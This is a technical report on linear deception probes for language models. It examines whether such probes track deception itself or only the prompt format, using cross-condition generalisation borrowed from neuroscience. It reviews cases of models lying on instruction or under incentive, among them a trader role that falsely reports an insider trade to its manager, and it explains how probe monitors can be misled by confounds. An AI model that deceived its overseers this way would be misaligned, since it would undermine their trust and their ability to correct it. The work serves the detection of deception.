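# Cross-condition generalisation as a test of whether a language model represents deception independently of prompt format

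## Probes, deception and prompt format: the question

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. A deception probe is meant to distinguish a model's deceptive responses from its honest ones, and many such probes make almost no errors. But an accurate probe may be detecting either something the model represents whenever it deceives or only the sort of prompt that researchers used to obtain the deception. One way to find out is to train the probe on one prompt format and test it on another. Neuroscientists apply the same procedure to brain recordings and call it cross-condition generalisation.

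*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) illustrates the problem. Nyoma collected honest and false answers from a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on twelve facts each from geography, science and history, and trained a probe on one subject at a time. In all six combinations of training and test subject, the probe ranked every lie above every honest answer. But the lies all came from prompts that opened by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers all came from short, direct questions. A detector of fiction games would have scored just as well, as Nyoma acknowledges, so we can't tell from these scores whether the probe detects lies or fiction games.

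### From tokens to activations

Current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens at each token as a running sum, the residual stream: every layer reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

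$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}.$$

$\Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}}$ comes from attention, which moves information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the current token's. $\Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$ comes from a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. It uses these to select a token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process.

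In this report, an activation is the vector $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, and that information stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. The activation at a word of the response can therefore hold information about anything that came before it, including the instructions, the template and the length of the prompt. This means the prompt can still affect the probe's input when a researcher gives the probe only the activations at response tokens.

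### Fitting a probe and scoring it

Most deception probes are linear. They multiply each entry of the activation $x$ by a weight and sum the results to get a deception score. Logistic regression finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ as close as possible to 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. With thousands of entries per activation and perhaps a few hundred examples, many choices of $w$ separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty determines which one is chosen.

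The alternative needs no fitting. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give it as

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

the mean activation of the deceptive examples minus the mean activation of the honest ones; the score of a new example is $\theta \cdot x$. If the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. Applied to Nyoma's data it would cancel the fact in question and keep the fiction game.

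A response has many tokens, so the researcher must also choose which ones to read. Nyoma used the last token. A common design, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, averages over most of the response. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe this design in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, the same factual statement follows in both cases, and the probe reads every token of the statement except the last five. A partial statement such as "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so at that point the probe has to rely on the effects of the instruction. The choice of token can decide the result. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained and tested probes on deception that no prompt had asked for. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 on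 the tokens of the response and 0.60 on the last token of the prompt.

AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores above a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive responses the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest responses the scores 0.6 and −0.3. The deceptive response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5. If every score changed sign, the AUROC would drop to 1/6, but the scores would still carry the same information, in reverse order.

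Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the absolute level of the scores. With a threshold at zero, the probe in the example classifies four of the five responses correctly. If a new prompt format added 10 to every score, the same threshold would mark all five responses as deceptive. Accuracy would fall to three out of five, while the AUROC would stay at 0.83.

Deception probes developed from probes for truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from activations whether a statement is true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) follows their method, using a small neural network at the statement's last token. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the earlier classifiers failed on simple negations. Marks and Tegmark (2024) suspected that those classifiers tracked features that were only correlated with truth in the training data, and turned to linear probes, including the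 difference of means.

### What counts as deception

The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false wherever it appears. If a researcher feeds it to a model in a list of statements, the model has asserted nothing. If the model gives Sydney as its answer because it never learned the right one, it has made an honest mistake. If it answers "Canberra" to a plain question but "Sydney" when instructed to answer falsely, it has told an instructed lie. The deception is spontaneous if the prompt only casts the model as a travel agent with unsold tours of Sydney, and it tells a customer that Sydney is the capital while still answering "Canberra" to the plain question.

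Published definitions of lying and deception differ in what they include. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false, even if the belief is wrong and the statement is true. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) does require one, defining strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude ordinary errors, openly fictional content and contradictions that a typing slip could explain.

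All of this depends on the word "belief", which researchers have to define in terms of behaviour. Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sample five answers per question from the model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, and discard the question if those answers disagree with the facts. Nyoma instead controls for honest mistakes by training a second model to give the same wrong answers without any training on the right ones. If a measurement distinguishes the lying model from this one, the wrong answers alone cannot explain the difference.

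The weak point is the assumption that a model still holds, under a deceptive prompt, the belief it showed under a neutral one. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini claimed to be Qwen so persistently that the researchers think the prompt changed its belief about itself, which would make the false answer sincere. This matters for any comparison of formats, because if a role-play prompt also changes what the model takes to be true, the response is no longer the same lie.

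Researchers also label instructed and spontaneous deception in different ways. Luikham built a set of each for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest, to fabricate (state something false) or to omit (leave the relevant fact out), and this instruction served as the label. In the spontaneous set, the prompt included an incentive to deceive but no such instruction, and a second language model judged whether the response was deceptive. Few of these prompts produced fabrications. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that models rarely deceive spontaneously, so they used deception games, pressure and disreputable personas to get enough examples.

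Here, "spontaneous" deception means only that the prompt does not ask for the deception. In a widely used test by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 plays a stock trader, receives an insider tip, trades on it and then has to report the trade to its manager. Nothing in the prompt directly asks for a lie. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the prompt still supplies the role, the objective and the pressure, so a false report does not establish that a deceptive aim originated in the model. That seems right, and the term does not imply that it did.

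### Who wrote the response

A response is on-policy if the model generated it, and off-policy if a researcher supplied the text and ran the model over it to collect activations. The blue-whale statement is off-policy. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on such statements and tested them on responses the model had written.

With supplied text, the experimenter can put the same words after an honest and a deceptive instruction, so the wording of the response cannot reveal the label. However, it is less clear that the model is lying. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that activations differ between lies a model writes and lies it is given, because the model chooses to lie in the first case and reproduces existing text in the second. Authorship can also reveal the label. If the model wrote all the lies in a data set and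 somebody else wrote the honest answers, a probe can succeed by telling the two authors apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues added supplied responses to their on-policy families of examples to prevent this.

Removing every such giveaway at once is hard. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a plain assistant and once as, for example, a staunch conspiracy theorist. They then placed both answers after the conspiracy-theorist prompt, so that the prompt no longer predicted the label. However, the model would not ordinarily have given the truthful answer after that prompt, so a probe that tracks how likely or how obedient a response is can now go wrong where it previously looked accurate.

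### Format, topic and kind of deception

"Generalisation" can mean that a probe works on material that differs from its training data in format, topic or kind of deception. Format is how the request is presented, including the template, wording, length, language and position of the lie. Topic is the subject of the fact involved. The kind of deception is what the model does and why. The prompts below start from one instructed lie and, as far as possible, change one of these at a time.

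| Change | Example prompt | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | Give a false answer to this question: what is the capital of Australia? | |
| Format | QUIZ SHEET. Item 1: capital of Australia. Write an incorrect answer in the box. | The fact; an instructed lie |
| Topic | Give a false answer to this question: what is the chemical symbol for gold? | The wording; an instructed lie |
| Kind of deception | You sell city tours and have twenty unsold places for Sydney. A customer wants to see the capital of Australia. Reply to the customer. | The fact |

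Nyoma's six perfect scores came from tests that changed the topic. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a test that changed only the format, though it concerns truth rather than deception. A probe trained on plain statements as raw text was tested on the same type of statement inside a chat template. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, compared with roughly 0.98 for a probe trained and tested within one format.

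Unlike format, the kind of deception cannot vary on its own. As the last row of the table shows, a prompt that creates an incentive to deceive has to be worded differently from one that orders the model to deceive, so a test across kinds is always partly a test across formats. Role-play is hard to classify as format or kind because it can be merely a template or can change what the model is doing.

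### Why held-out accuracy cannot answer the question

Researchers routinely test a probe on examples held out from training. This test can expose a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a feature common to the whole data set, because the held-out examples have that feature too.

Suppose that, in data like Nyoma's, deception shifts the activation by a vector $\delta$ and the fiction-game template shifts it by a vector $\tau$. Every deceptive example has both shifts and every honest example has neither, so the two classes differ by $\delta + \tau$. Any probe with direction $w$ will do well if $w \cdot (\delta + \tau)$ is large compared with the noise, even if $w \cdot \delta = 0$ and the probe does not respond to the deception shift at all. More examples of the same kind improve the estimate of $\delta + \tau$ but don't help separate $\delta$ from $\tau$.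 The unmodified persona data of von Klinski and colleagues had this flaw, since the system prompt alone predicted the label, and they point out that several published probes were trained on data with the same flaw.

Putting honest and deceptive responses into the same template removes $\tau$ from the difference, so the experiment measures $\delta_A$, the shift that deception produces in format A. However much data we collect in format A, we cannot tell from it whether $\delta_B$, the corresponding shift in format B, points the same way. A model that distinguished honesty from deception in an unrelated way in each format would still yield a perfect probe for each one.

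*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that two probes can perform equally well on one kind of trial and very differently on another. In the paper's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The probes are trained to recover the true bit from ally trials. The required answer always matches the true bit on these trials, so the training data cannot determine which of the two a probe tracks. On rival trials, they are always opposite. For one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on that version with one carried over unchanged from a reference version. Both recovered the bit on held-out ally trials with an accuracy of 1.000. On the same set of rival trials, the fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe 0.986.

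The gap also appears with deception labels. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested on the same data set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten sets. Their standard instruction-trained probe, applied to the same ten sets without retraining, averaged 0.689 and fell to 0.374 on one, where honest responses tended to score as more deceptive than lies. Those ten sets differ from the training data in the kind of deception as well as in format, so the drop alone does not identify the cause. To isolate format, an experimenter has to keep the fact and the kind of deception the same, write the honest and deceptive prompts in the same format, and score the probe on a format it was not trained on. Neuroscientists average such scores over the different ways of holding out conditions and call the result cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP).

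## Cross-condition generalisation in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also train classifiers on neural activity and have to work out what a successful classifier is detecting. *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition* describes a typical case. Participants judged personality descriptions with reference to a person indicated by a cue such as "Mother" or "Queen". A classifier could identify the person from brain activity, but perhaps only because the cue words look different. The researchers therefore trained it to distinguish "Mother" from "Queen" and tested it on "Present Self" and "Past Self". It succeeded, and so did a classifier trained the other way round. The two pairs of cues have little in common visually, so the researchers attributed the result to social distance.

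*Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) named this kind of analysis and reviewed its uses, such as matching neural patterns across the senses. Researchers interpret success as a sign that the neural code tolerates whatever differs between the training and test conditions, as *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing* explains. The test can't rule out a confound that the two sets share. For example, if people picture their mother more vividly than the Queen, and their present self more vividly than their past self, a classifier trained on one pair could succeed on the other by detecting vividness.

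Many of these studies examined one variable at a time. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a general measurement. They tested every way of dividing their conditions into two equal groups, averaged over the choices of which conditions to hold out, and compared the scores with those of a random arrangement.

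### The monkeys' task

Each of two monkeys held down a button while one of four fractal images appeared on a screen. Depending on the image, the correct response was either to release the button after the image disappeared or to keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. Correct responses to the other two earned no drink but avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without any signal. Every image now required the opposite response, and two of the images swapped their rewards.

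Bernardi and colleagues call each set of rules a context. No single image, response or reward reveals the context, so a monkey has to infer it from recent trials. The monkeys usually got the first image wrong after the rules changed. They then did better than chance on the other three images, although they had not yet seen them under the new rules.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. Each condition has a unique combination of context, value (whether a correct response earns a drink) and action (release or hold). There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Each of these balanced dichotomies is a variable the brain might represent, and context, value and action are three of them.

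The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, a region associated with memory, and the rest in two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (414) and the anterior cingulate cortex (335). They counted each neuron's spikes within a time window and combined the counts into a population vector with one entry per neuron. They had recorded only small groups of neurons at once, so they assembled each vector from different trials of the same condition. These vectors correspond to the activations in a language model.

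### Holding out conditions instead of trials

In ordinary cross-validation, the researchers set aside five trials of every condition, trained a linear classifier on the remaining trials and tested it on the ones they had set aside. All eight conditions appeared in both sets, so the classifier only had to cope with the variation from one trial to the next. To measure CCGP, they split the data by condition. For context, the procedure is:

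1. Put the four conditions of context 1 on one side and the four of context 2 on the other.
2. Choose three conditions from each side and train a linear classifier on their trials.
3. Test the classifier on the two conditions left over, one from each side.
4. Repeat this for all 16 choices of held-out conditions and average the accuracies.

Bernardi and colleagues define a variable as abstract if its CCGP differs significantly from what it would be if the conditions were at random locations. They describe such a variable as being in an "abstract format", where "format" means the arrangement of neural activity, not prompt format.

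### Four arrangements of four points

The difference between the two tests is easiest to see with only the two images that swapped rewards, each in both contexts. This leaves half the conditions, and the mean activity in each is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. There are three ways to divide the four points into pairs, by context, by value or by image. Bernardi and colleagues compare four arrangements of these points.

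| Arrangement of the points | Variables that decode in ordinary cross-validation | Variables that generalise to held-out conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Context, value, image | None |
| Clustered by context | Context | Context |
| Square | Context, value | Context, value |
| Distorted square | Context, value, image | Context, value |

With enough neurons and not too much noise, a plane can separate any two randomly placed points from the other two, so every variable can be decoded in the first row. But if a plane is trained to separate the contexts using only the two rewarded conditions, each unrewarded condition is equally likely to fall on either side of it. In the clustered arrangement, the two points of each context lie together, so a plane that separates the contexts on the rewarded conditions also separates them on the unrewarded ones. If the points within a cluster differ only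 by noise, context is the only variable that can be decoded.

In the square, the horizontal coordinate is −1 in context 1 and +1 in context 2, and the vertical coordinate is −1 without a reward and +1 with one. Each image then occupies two diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line separates one diagonal from the other.

With only four points, the classifier trains on one condition from each side, and there are four ways to choose them. If the variable is context and both training conditions are in the top row, the boundary is the vertical line through the centre, which classifies both bottom corners correctly. Training on the bottom row works equally well. If the training conditions are diagonally opposite, the boundary runs through the other two corners and the classifier performs at chance. CCGP is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75, the value Bernardi and colleagues give for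 this arrangement. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube and three training conditions from each side, CCGP is 1.

A deception experiment with two prompt formats has the same layout, with deception in place of context and prompt format in place of value. A diagonal choice would mean training on honest responses in one format and deceptive responses in the other, so format would predict the label. Training in one format and testing in the other excludes diagonal choices, so the maximum score is 1 instead of 0.75.

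The distorted square is the most realistic of the four arrangements. Moving its corners off their common plane makes the image variable decodable, and decoders for context and value still generalise if the distortion is moderate. Ordinary cross-validation cannot distinguish this arrangement from the random one because all three variables can be decoded in both.

On the undistorted square, CCGP for the image variable is 0, below the chance level of 0.5. Whichever two corners the classifier trains on, it gets the other two wrong, because the direction that separates the images on one side of the square is reversed on the opposite side. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a similar below-chance score in recordings from people pursuing prey on a screen. A classifier trained to decode from neural activity whether the participant was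 on the left or right scored 0.73 on the position of the chosen prey and 0.32 on the position of the other prey. Both scores were far from chance, and the researchers interpret the second as an inverted axis. Averaging over held-out conditions can hide a consistent reversal like this one, because the mean of the two scores, 0.525, would look like no generalisation.

### Shattering dimensionality and parallelism

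Bernardi and colleagues measure shattering dimensionality, the mean accuracy of a linear classifier over all balanced dichotomies in ordinary cross-validation. A high value means that a linear readout could produce many different responses from the same neural activity, but it tends to conflict with generalisation. In a simulation, the researchers placed eight conditions at the corners of a cube and moved each corner in a random direction. Shattering dimensionality and CCGP could both be close to 1 when there was little noise, but with more noise, one rose as the other fell.

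Their other measure, the parallelism score, needs no classifier. Let $f(c)$ be the mean activity in condition $c$, let $p_1,\dots,p_4$ be the conditions on one side of a dichotomy and $n_1,\dots,n_4$ those on the other, and let $P$ be a way of pairing the two sides. Each pair has a coding direction

$$v_i=\frac{f(p_i)-f(n_{P(i)})}{\lVert f(p_i)-f(n_{P(i)})\rVert},$$

and the score is the average cosine between these directions for the best pairing:

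$$\text{PS}=\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j} v_i\cdot v_j .$$

The factor is 1/6 because four directions form six pairs. The two sides can be paired in 24 ways, and the researchers take the maximum over these because they don't want to assume which conditions belong together. For randomly placed points in a space with many dimensions, the coding directions are nearly orthogonal, so the score is close to 0.

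A high parallelism score usually goes with a high CCGP, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee one. For example, the four conditions can form a trapezoid, where the coding directions are parallel but one pair of conditions is much closer together than the other. Suppose the training conditions lie at −5 and 5 along the coding direction, the test conditions lie at −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The parallelism score is 1 and the classifier is almost perfect on the training conditions, but it classifies only about 69% of the test trials correctly.

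When the conditions form a parallelogram, generalisation fails for a different reason. If the training conditions lie at −1 and 1 and the test conditions at 2 and 4, the directions are again identical, but both test conditions fall on the same side of the boundary at 0, so accuracy is 0.5. The AUROC ignores such shifts and would be 1 with little noise. The shape of the noise can also matter, since a classifier trained on noisy trials may tilt its boundary away from the one given by the condition means alone.

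### What to compare the scores with

The researchers used two null models to judge whether a score is higher than chance would produce. The first is a shuffle, which assigns each trial to a random condition, separately for each neuron. The shuffle is a suitable baseline for decoding because it removes nearly all the information about the conditions. It is a poor baseline for CCGP because real conditions can differ without being arranged systematically. A few of them may line up by luck, and a classifier will then generalise better than it does on shuffled data.

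The geometric null keeps the conditions distinct but randomises their positions. The researchers drew eight new condition means from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, then rescaled them so that the total variance across conditions matched the data. They moved each condition's cloud of trials to its new mean and shuffled the neuron labels separately for each cloud, which preserved the shape of the noise but changed its orientation. They then calculated CCGP as before and repeated the procedure many times.

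The average score under this null is 0.5, but individual arrangements can score well above or below that. When the clouds are compact, nearly all the trials of a held-out condition fall on the same side of the boundary, so the decoder classifies nearly all of them correctly or nearly all of them incorrectly. These chance results average out less when there are fewer conditions, and a deception study with two prompt formats has only four. For each measure, Bernardi and colleagues used the null that gave the wider range of chance scores, which was the geometric null for CCGP and the shuffle null for decoding and parallelism.

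The researchers advise against treating the other 34 dichotomies as a null distribution for context. The dichotomies are overlapping groupings of the same eight points, so their scores are correlated. Comparing context with the others can show how it ranks among the variables, but not how likely its score would be in data without structure.

### Decodable without being abstract

The researchers first analysed activity in a window that ended 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, before the recorded areas could respond to it. This activity still reflected the previous trial. Most of the 35 dichotomies could be decoded from it, but very few had a CCGP above chance. Context and value had a CCGP above chance in all three areas. Action had one only in the two frontal areas, although it could also be decoded in the hippocampus.

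In the second window, 100 to 1,000 milliseconds after the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose from 0.70–0.75 to 0.88–0.89. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier decoded context with an accuracy of about 0.9, but CCGP for context was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex during the first window, decoding accuracy was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8. Two populations of neurons can therefore support equally accurate decoding but differ in whether the classifier generalises to other conditions.

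The monkeys needed the context at just this point in the trial because they had to combine it with the image to choose an action. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that combining context and image nonlinearly may raise the dimensionality of the activity and lower CCGP for context, though they would need to record more neurons to test this. If they are right, a variable can lose its abstract geometry because the brain is using it to choose an action.

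High CCGP does not require a perfectly factorised code. The researchers simulated such a code by placing the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusting its side lengths until CCGP matched the recordings. In all three areas, the measured shattering dimensionality was higher than in any of 100 such simulations. Context and value were represented abstractly, but the activity also contained considerable structure that no set of independent axes would produce.

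The geometry was also related to behaviour. The researchers trained classifiers on correct trials and tested them on trials in which the monkey made a mistake. Compared with correct test trials, CCGP for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex, and all three falls were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, and none of these falls was significant. However, the falls in decoding accuracy are not much smaller than those in CCGP, and their standard deviations are about three times as large because errors were rare. The results therefore support a link between the geometry and performance, but they don't establish that decoding was unaffected.

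CCGP also does not measure how an animal would behave in a situation it has never met. The monkeys had experienced all eight conditions many times, so the held-out conditions were new only to the classifier. Bernardi and colleagues assume that generalisation across such conditions is a good proxy for generalisation to new ones, at least when the new ones are not too different. Similarly, a prompt format missing from a probe's training data may be common in the text the language model learned from.

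### A network with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which variables should be abstract in a brain, so Bernardi and colleagues also tested their measures on a small neural network. They trained it on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. The eight digits served as the conditions, which again gave 35 dichotomies. Since the images have no particular grouping by parity or size, any such grouping in the network had to come from training.

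In the second of the network's two hidden layers, a classifier could decode all 35 dichotomies with an accuracy close to 1. Only parity and size had a CCGP significantly different from the geometric null, and these also had the two highest parallelism scores. For the other dichotomies, such as 1, 2, 5 and 8 versus the rest, a classifier trained on six of the digits did not generalise to the remaining two.

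Here the method identified exactly the variables the network had learned to report. However, the network did not need abstract geometry to report them, because a linear output layer could have read any of the 35 dichotomies from the same activity. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that abstract geometry also emerges in networks that learn many tasks at once, even if only a fraction of the tasks are closely related to the underlying variables.

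### The method in people and language models

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) studied single neurons in patients performing a task that also required inference. It found abstract geometry only in the hippocampus, and only after the patients had learned to infer. This suggested comparing sessions in which a participant infers the rule change with sessions in which they relearn each response separately.

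Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, made the same comparison with a text version of the task. Four invented words, such as "baf", replaced the images, and the responses were "left" and "right". Correct responses earned $25 or $5, and incorrect ones earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct response to every word reversed without warning. The model read the record of all past trials, one per line, followed by the current word. The researchers took as its response whichever of "left" and "right" it rated as more likely to come next. The variable studied was the context of the task, not deception, and the text layout stayed the same throughout.

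Eleven open-weight Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each completed 30 sessions. A session counted as showing inference if, after the first evidence that the rules had changed, the model responded correctly to the next new word more often than chance. Only 16.2% of sessions met this criterion.

The eight conditions were the combinations of context, response and payoff, and the CCGP procedure was the same as for the monkeys, with 16 choices of held-out conditions. The geometric null was different. Zeng and Wang shuffled the entries of the activations separately for each condition instead of drawing new means. This leaves the length of each mean vector and the sum of its entries unchanged, so it randomises the arrangement less thoroughly than the original. They measured activations just before the current word appeared and again after it, when the model was about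 to respond. For context, with all intermediate layers combined, the averages were:

| Measure | Before the word, without inference | Before the word, with inference | After the word, without inference | After the word, with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Parallelism score | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

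All three measures were higher in sessions with inference, but the contrast is less clean than in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. After the word, decoding accuracy was 0.133 higher and CCGP 0.090 higher, so the sessions differed in how accurately context could be decoded as well as in how its representation was arranged. Before the word, CCGP was close to 0.9 even in sessions without inference, so an abstract representation of context was evidently not enough for the model to use it.

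Model size may also explain part of the difference between sessions, because Zeng and Wang pooled sessions from all eleven models. Larger models inferred more often, and context tended to be more decodable in them.

The result also depended on the layer. Zeng and Wang divided the intermediate layers into a lower, a middle and a higher third. After the word appeared, sessions with inference had their largest advantage in the higher third, where their CCGP for context was 0.155 above that of sessions without inference. In a separate analysis, they trained a classifier to distinguish the contexts using some of the words and tested it on others. In the higher layers, its CCGP was 0.916 with inference and 0.814 without. By contrast, the identity of the current word could be decoded almost perfectly at every depth, and it generalised across contexts whether or not the model inferred the change.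 Because a variable can be abstract in one part of a model and much less so in another, a failure to generalise at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

Zeng and Wang also ran two interventions. In the first, they fine-tuned the models to predict the responses and payoffs in new sessions of the task, with different invented words from those in the evaluation. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. CCGP for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638, although the training rewarded neither. Decoding accuracy also rose, from 0.750 to 0.869.

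The second intervention worked in the opposite direction. The researchers trained the models only to make their coding directions parallel, separately for context, response and payoff, without the usual objective of predicting text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first trial that required inference rose from 0.45 to 0.63. When they applied this training to the lower layers alone, accuracy rose by 0.048, which was not significant, compared with 0.166 for the middle layers and 0.206 for the higher ones.

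Zeng and Wang conclude that abstract geometry contributes to inference. The second intervention is the better evidence because it targeted the geometry directly. But the training procedure sorted the activations by the true context, the correct response and the payoff to calculate the coding directions. The models may therefore have learned about the task from those labels, apart from any benefit of parallel directions. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would help separate the two effects.

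## What "format-invariant" can mean

When a deception probe trained on one prompt format works on another, researchers may call the representation behind it format-invariant, general or abstract. These words can stand for any of five claims, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Deception is decodable within each format. For every format, a probe trained on that format separates deceptive from honest responses.
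2. A single probe, fitted on examples from all the formats together, ranks deceptive responses above honest ones in each of them.
3. The coding directions are aligned, so a probe trained on one format ranks the examples of another format correctly.
4. The direction and the threshold both carry over, so the probe also classifies the examples of another format correctly without any adjustment.
5. The activations do not depend on the format at all, though they still depend on whether the response is deceptive.

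Without its second half, claim 5 would be true of a model that was insensitive to both deception and format. Each claim implies all the weaker ones but not the next stronger one.

### The additive model

Take two formats, A and B, and let $y$ be $+1$ for deceptive responses and $-1$ for honest ones. The mean activation in format $f$ is

$$\mu_{f,y} = m + g_f + y\,d_f .$$

Here $m$ is the mean of all four conditions, $g_f$ is the offset that the format adds to both honest and deceptive responses, and $d_f$ is half the difference between the deceptive and the honest mean. The coding direction in format $f$ is therefore $2d_f$. If we set $g_A + g_B = 0$, the equation can describe any four means exactly, so it assumes nothing about how a language model represents deception. The important properties are whether $d_A$ and $d_B$ point the same way and how the offsets lie relative to them.

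A new prompt can change both parts. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits several types of transformation to the changes that a new prompt produces in a model's activations. In a model that takes images as input, prompting moved all the activations together and also separated the images by whichever attribute the prompt asked about. Those prompts set different tasks, which is a larger change than a new format. Only rewording a prompt left the fitted transformations largely the same.

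### AUROC and accuracy on a new format

Suppose we apply a probe with weights $w$, trained on format A, to format B. The scores of deceptive examples have mean $w \cdot (m + g_B) + w \cdot d_B$, and those of honest examples have mean $w \cdot (m + g_B) - w \cdot d_B$. We assume the scores within each class are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$.

The AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive score minus a random honest one is positive. This difference is also normal. Its mean is $2\,w \cdot d_B$, because the other terms cancel, and its variance is $s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$. Therefore

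$$\text{AUROC}_{A \to B} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\,w \cdot d_B}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\;w \cdot d_B}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. The offset $g_B$ has dropped out.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove a slightly more general version. If the two classes have different spreads, $s^2$ is the average of their variances. Only the scores, not the activations, have to be normal. In the language models they tested, most score distributions were roughly normal.

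Accuracy also depends on the threshold. With balanced classes, training on format A ideally puts the threshold halfway between the two class means, at $w \cdot (m + g_A)$. In format B, the midpoint has moved by

$$\beta = w \cdot (g_B - g_A),$$

which is the baseline shift as the probe registers it. A deceptive response falls on the correct side of the old threshold with probability $\Phi((w \cdot d_B + \beta)/s)$, and an honest one with probability $\Phi((w \cdot d_B - \beta)/s)$. If half the test responses are deceptive,

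$$\text{accuracy}_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d_B + \beta}{s}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d_B - \beta}{s}\right)\right].$$

Without a baseline shift, this reduces to $\Phi(w \cdot d_B / s)$. When the shift is large in either direction, the probe gives nearly every example the same label, so accuracy approaches 50%.

Suppose activations have only two entries, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 along each axis. In format A, the honest mean is (0, 0) and the deceptive mean is (2, 0). In format B, these means are (3, 4) and (5, 4). Both formats have $d_f = (1, 0)$, and the offsets differ by $g_B - g_A = (3, 4)$. A probe trained on format A has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 1.

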